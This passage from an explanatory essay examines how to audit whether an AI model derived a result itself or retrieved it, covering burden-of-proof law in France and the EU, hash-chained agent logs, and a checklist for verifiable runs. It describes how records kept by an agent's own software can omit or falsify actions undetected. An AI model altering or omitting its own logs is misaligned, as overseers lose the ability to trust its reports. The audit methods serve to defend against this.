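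| Who can run it | Whoever ran the model, and outsiders if the records are public | The developer, or anyone if the data is public or the dates are known | Anyone with a chat window for simple tests; others need the model's probabilities or weights |
| Usual failure | Missing sessions, or a trace that leaves out recall | A search that misses a paraphrase or a whole data source | A test that misses an idea stored without its wording |

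An investigator should report what they did separately from what they infer. The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes "I found none of the material", which is a fact, from "None of the material was present", which may not be. A report on a search of training data should likewise name the datasets, the search method and anything left out, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a search that finds nothing.

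### Who should have to prove it

Usually only the developer can search a model's training data, which makes it hard for anyone else to prove what is in it. For example, the press publisher Like Company brought a claim in Hungary over the use of its news articles by Google's Gemini chatbot, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on these articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical. But he accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions.

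A French bill would make such claims easier to bring. If something about an AI system's development, deployment or output made it plausible that the provider had used a protected work, a civil court would presume that it had, unless the provider proved otherwise. This appears to go further than the rule in English copyright trials, where the accused may have to produce evidence but the accuser must still persuade the court. The law firm Dreyfus writes in *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) that the bill changes the rules of evidence without creating a new right.

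The French Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly ran out of time to debate it on 19 November (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026, which also quotes the bill's text).

The main argument for the bill is that a right is of little use if its owner can't get the evidence to enforce it. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in the French legal journal La Semaine Juridique, argues that secrecy about training data defeats the right to a legal remedy. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion article in Journal du Net, objects that the bill would require providers to prove a negative, which the article calls impossible. It also predicts more lawsuits and harm to French AI companies.

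The objection about proving a negative is partly right. A developer can't show that no version of an idea ever reached its model, but it can search its data and measure how well the search works. For example, an auditor could hide 100 known passages in the data, half of them reworded, and count how many the search finds. That count would replace one of the invented figures in the example with a measurement.

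A fair compromise would be to ask the complainant first for something specific, such as a dated draft and evidence that it reached the developer, so that not just anyone could force a company to carry out expensive searches. The developer would then have to search its data and report the result, since the complainant may otherwise have no way to continue.

*Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), which failed, proposed a different compromise that would have exempted providers from the presumption if they met the EU AI Act's transparency duties. Those duties include publishing a summary of the training data, but the summary would rarely be detailed enough to settle a dispute over a single proof.

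Developers also have good reasons not to publish everything. Training data and logs can contain private conversations, so releasing them to help one user could expose thousands of others. The choice of data is often a trade secret, and competitors could learn from a model's reasoning traces. Searching and reviewing the records takes time and money. These reasons support having an independent auditor search under a confidentiality agreement, rather than refusing all searches.

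When no rule requires disclosure, a developer's refusal to open its records is weak evidence of retrieval. Suppose 90% of developers would refuse if the model had retrieved the answer, and 80% would refuse even if it had derived it. A refusal would then multiply the odds of derivation by about 0.9, which hardly changes them. If developers routinely allowed confidential searches, a refusal would be much stronger evidence of retrieval.

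### Tamper-evident logs

An auditor also needs to know that nobody changed a log after the dispute began. Developers can make changes detectable with a hash chain, which works like Git's commit identifiers. Each log entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of the previous entry. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps.

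However, someone who controls the log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the developer has to give a recent hash to someone else, who can confirm when they received it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that outsiders still have to trust an operator who runs their own log, even if the log only allows new entries.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that publishes these fingerprints on a public blockchain. It works in four steps:

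1. Record each action by the agent and calculate its hash.
2. After every 100 actions, combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash remains.
3. Combine this hash with the one from the previous batch.
4. Publish the result on the blockchain, which also records the time.

An auditor can check that an action belongs to a batch of 100 with about seven other hashes, without seeing the other actions. The system added about 48 microseconds per action, and publishing cost $2.30 for every 100,000 actions. At that price, fingerprinting the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged on Navier–Stokes would cost about $62. Storing and reviewing the messages would cost far more, but the price of timestamps is a poor reason to omit them. If both sides already trust the same timestamping service, they may not need a blockchain.

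The system also partly addresses the privacy problem by encrypting each action with its own key, so a developer can give an auditor the keys to three actions out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a court could demand the key to a whole batch. They also leave the model's reasoning out of the log because recording it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns and model providers' contracts may forbid it. This omission would be a serious loss in a dispute about whether the model derived its answer.

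A hash chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. In an invented example from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail server shows four. Only the server's separate record reveals that something may be missing. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

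Few systems have such a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software operating the agent wrote the record. When the experimenters altered some records, even the best reader noticed only half of the changes. A separate ledger of what passed between the software and the model made it possible to find both missing and added entries. For a disputed proof, a server between the agent and the internet could keep a similar list of every page the agent received.

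### A checklist for a run that someone may question

Before the run, the developer should write down what it will claim and which records would test the claim. Zhao recommends deciding the scope, the records, who writes them and the rule for reaching a verdict before anyone reads the records. "The model worked it out by itself" is too vague to check. "No file or web page containing a proof entered the context window during this run" is much better, because one logged lookup that returned a proof would disprove it. Supporting it requires a complete log. If part of the log is missing and the rest contains no such lookup, the verdict should be "undecidable".

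The developer should then take these steps:

1. Fix the training data and the model before the run, and publish their fingerprints. An investigator can then confirm that they are examining the same files. Matching fingerprints don't show that the model was trained on that data, which would take a method such as proof of training data.

2. Log every input with a tamper-evident timestamp, including prompts, files, search results and advice from staff. Even "try this approach again" can matter, because it tells the model which approach looked promising to a person. A system that the agent can't control should keep a second record of the files and pages it receives.

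3. Keep failed attempts, with their full reasoning traces. They can show whether the key step developed gradually or appeared complete.

4. Report the number of attempts. In the worked example, 40% of retrieved answers come with real false starts. A developer who makes five attempts and publishes the most convincing trace would have about a 92% chance of finding false starts even if the model retrieved the answer every time. If the model derived the answer, the chance would be about 99%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 1.5 to less than 1.1.

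5. Repeat the run with the same model, tools and settings. This shows whether the published run was typical, though a model that memorized the answer may recall it every time. If possible, repeat it with a model whose training ended before the suspected source existed.

6. Let an outsider choose which logs to inspect, after the developer has published the fingerprints of all of them. If 50 of 1,000 logs contain a lookup of the answer, a random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one log contains the lookup, the chance is just 6%. The outsider should therefore also be free to request particular logs, starting with the one where the key step first appears.
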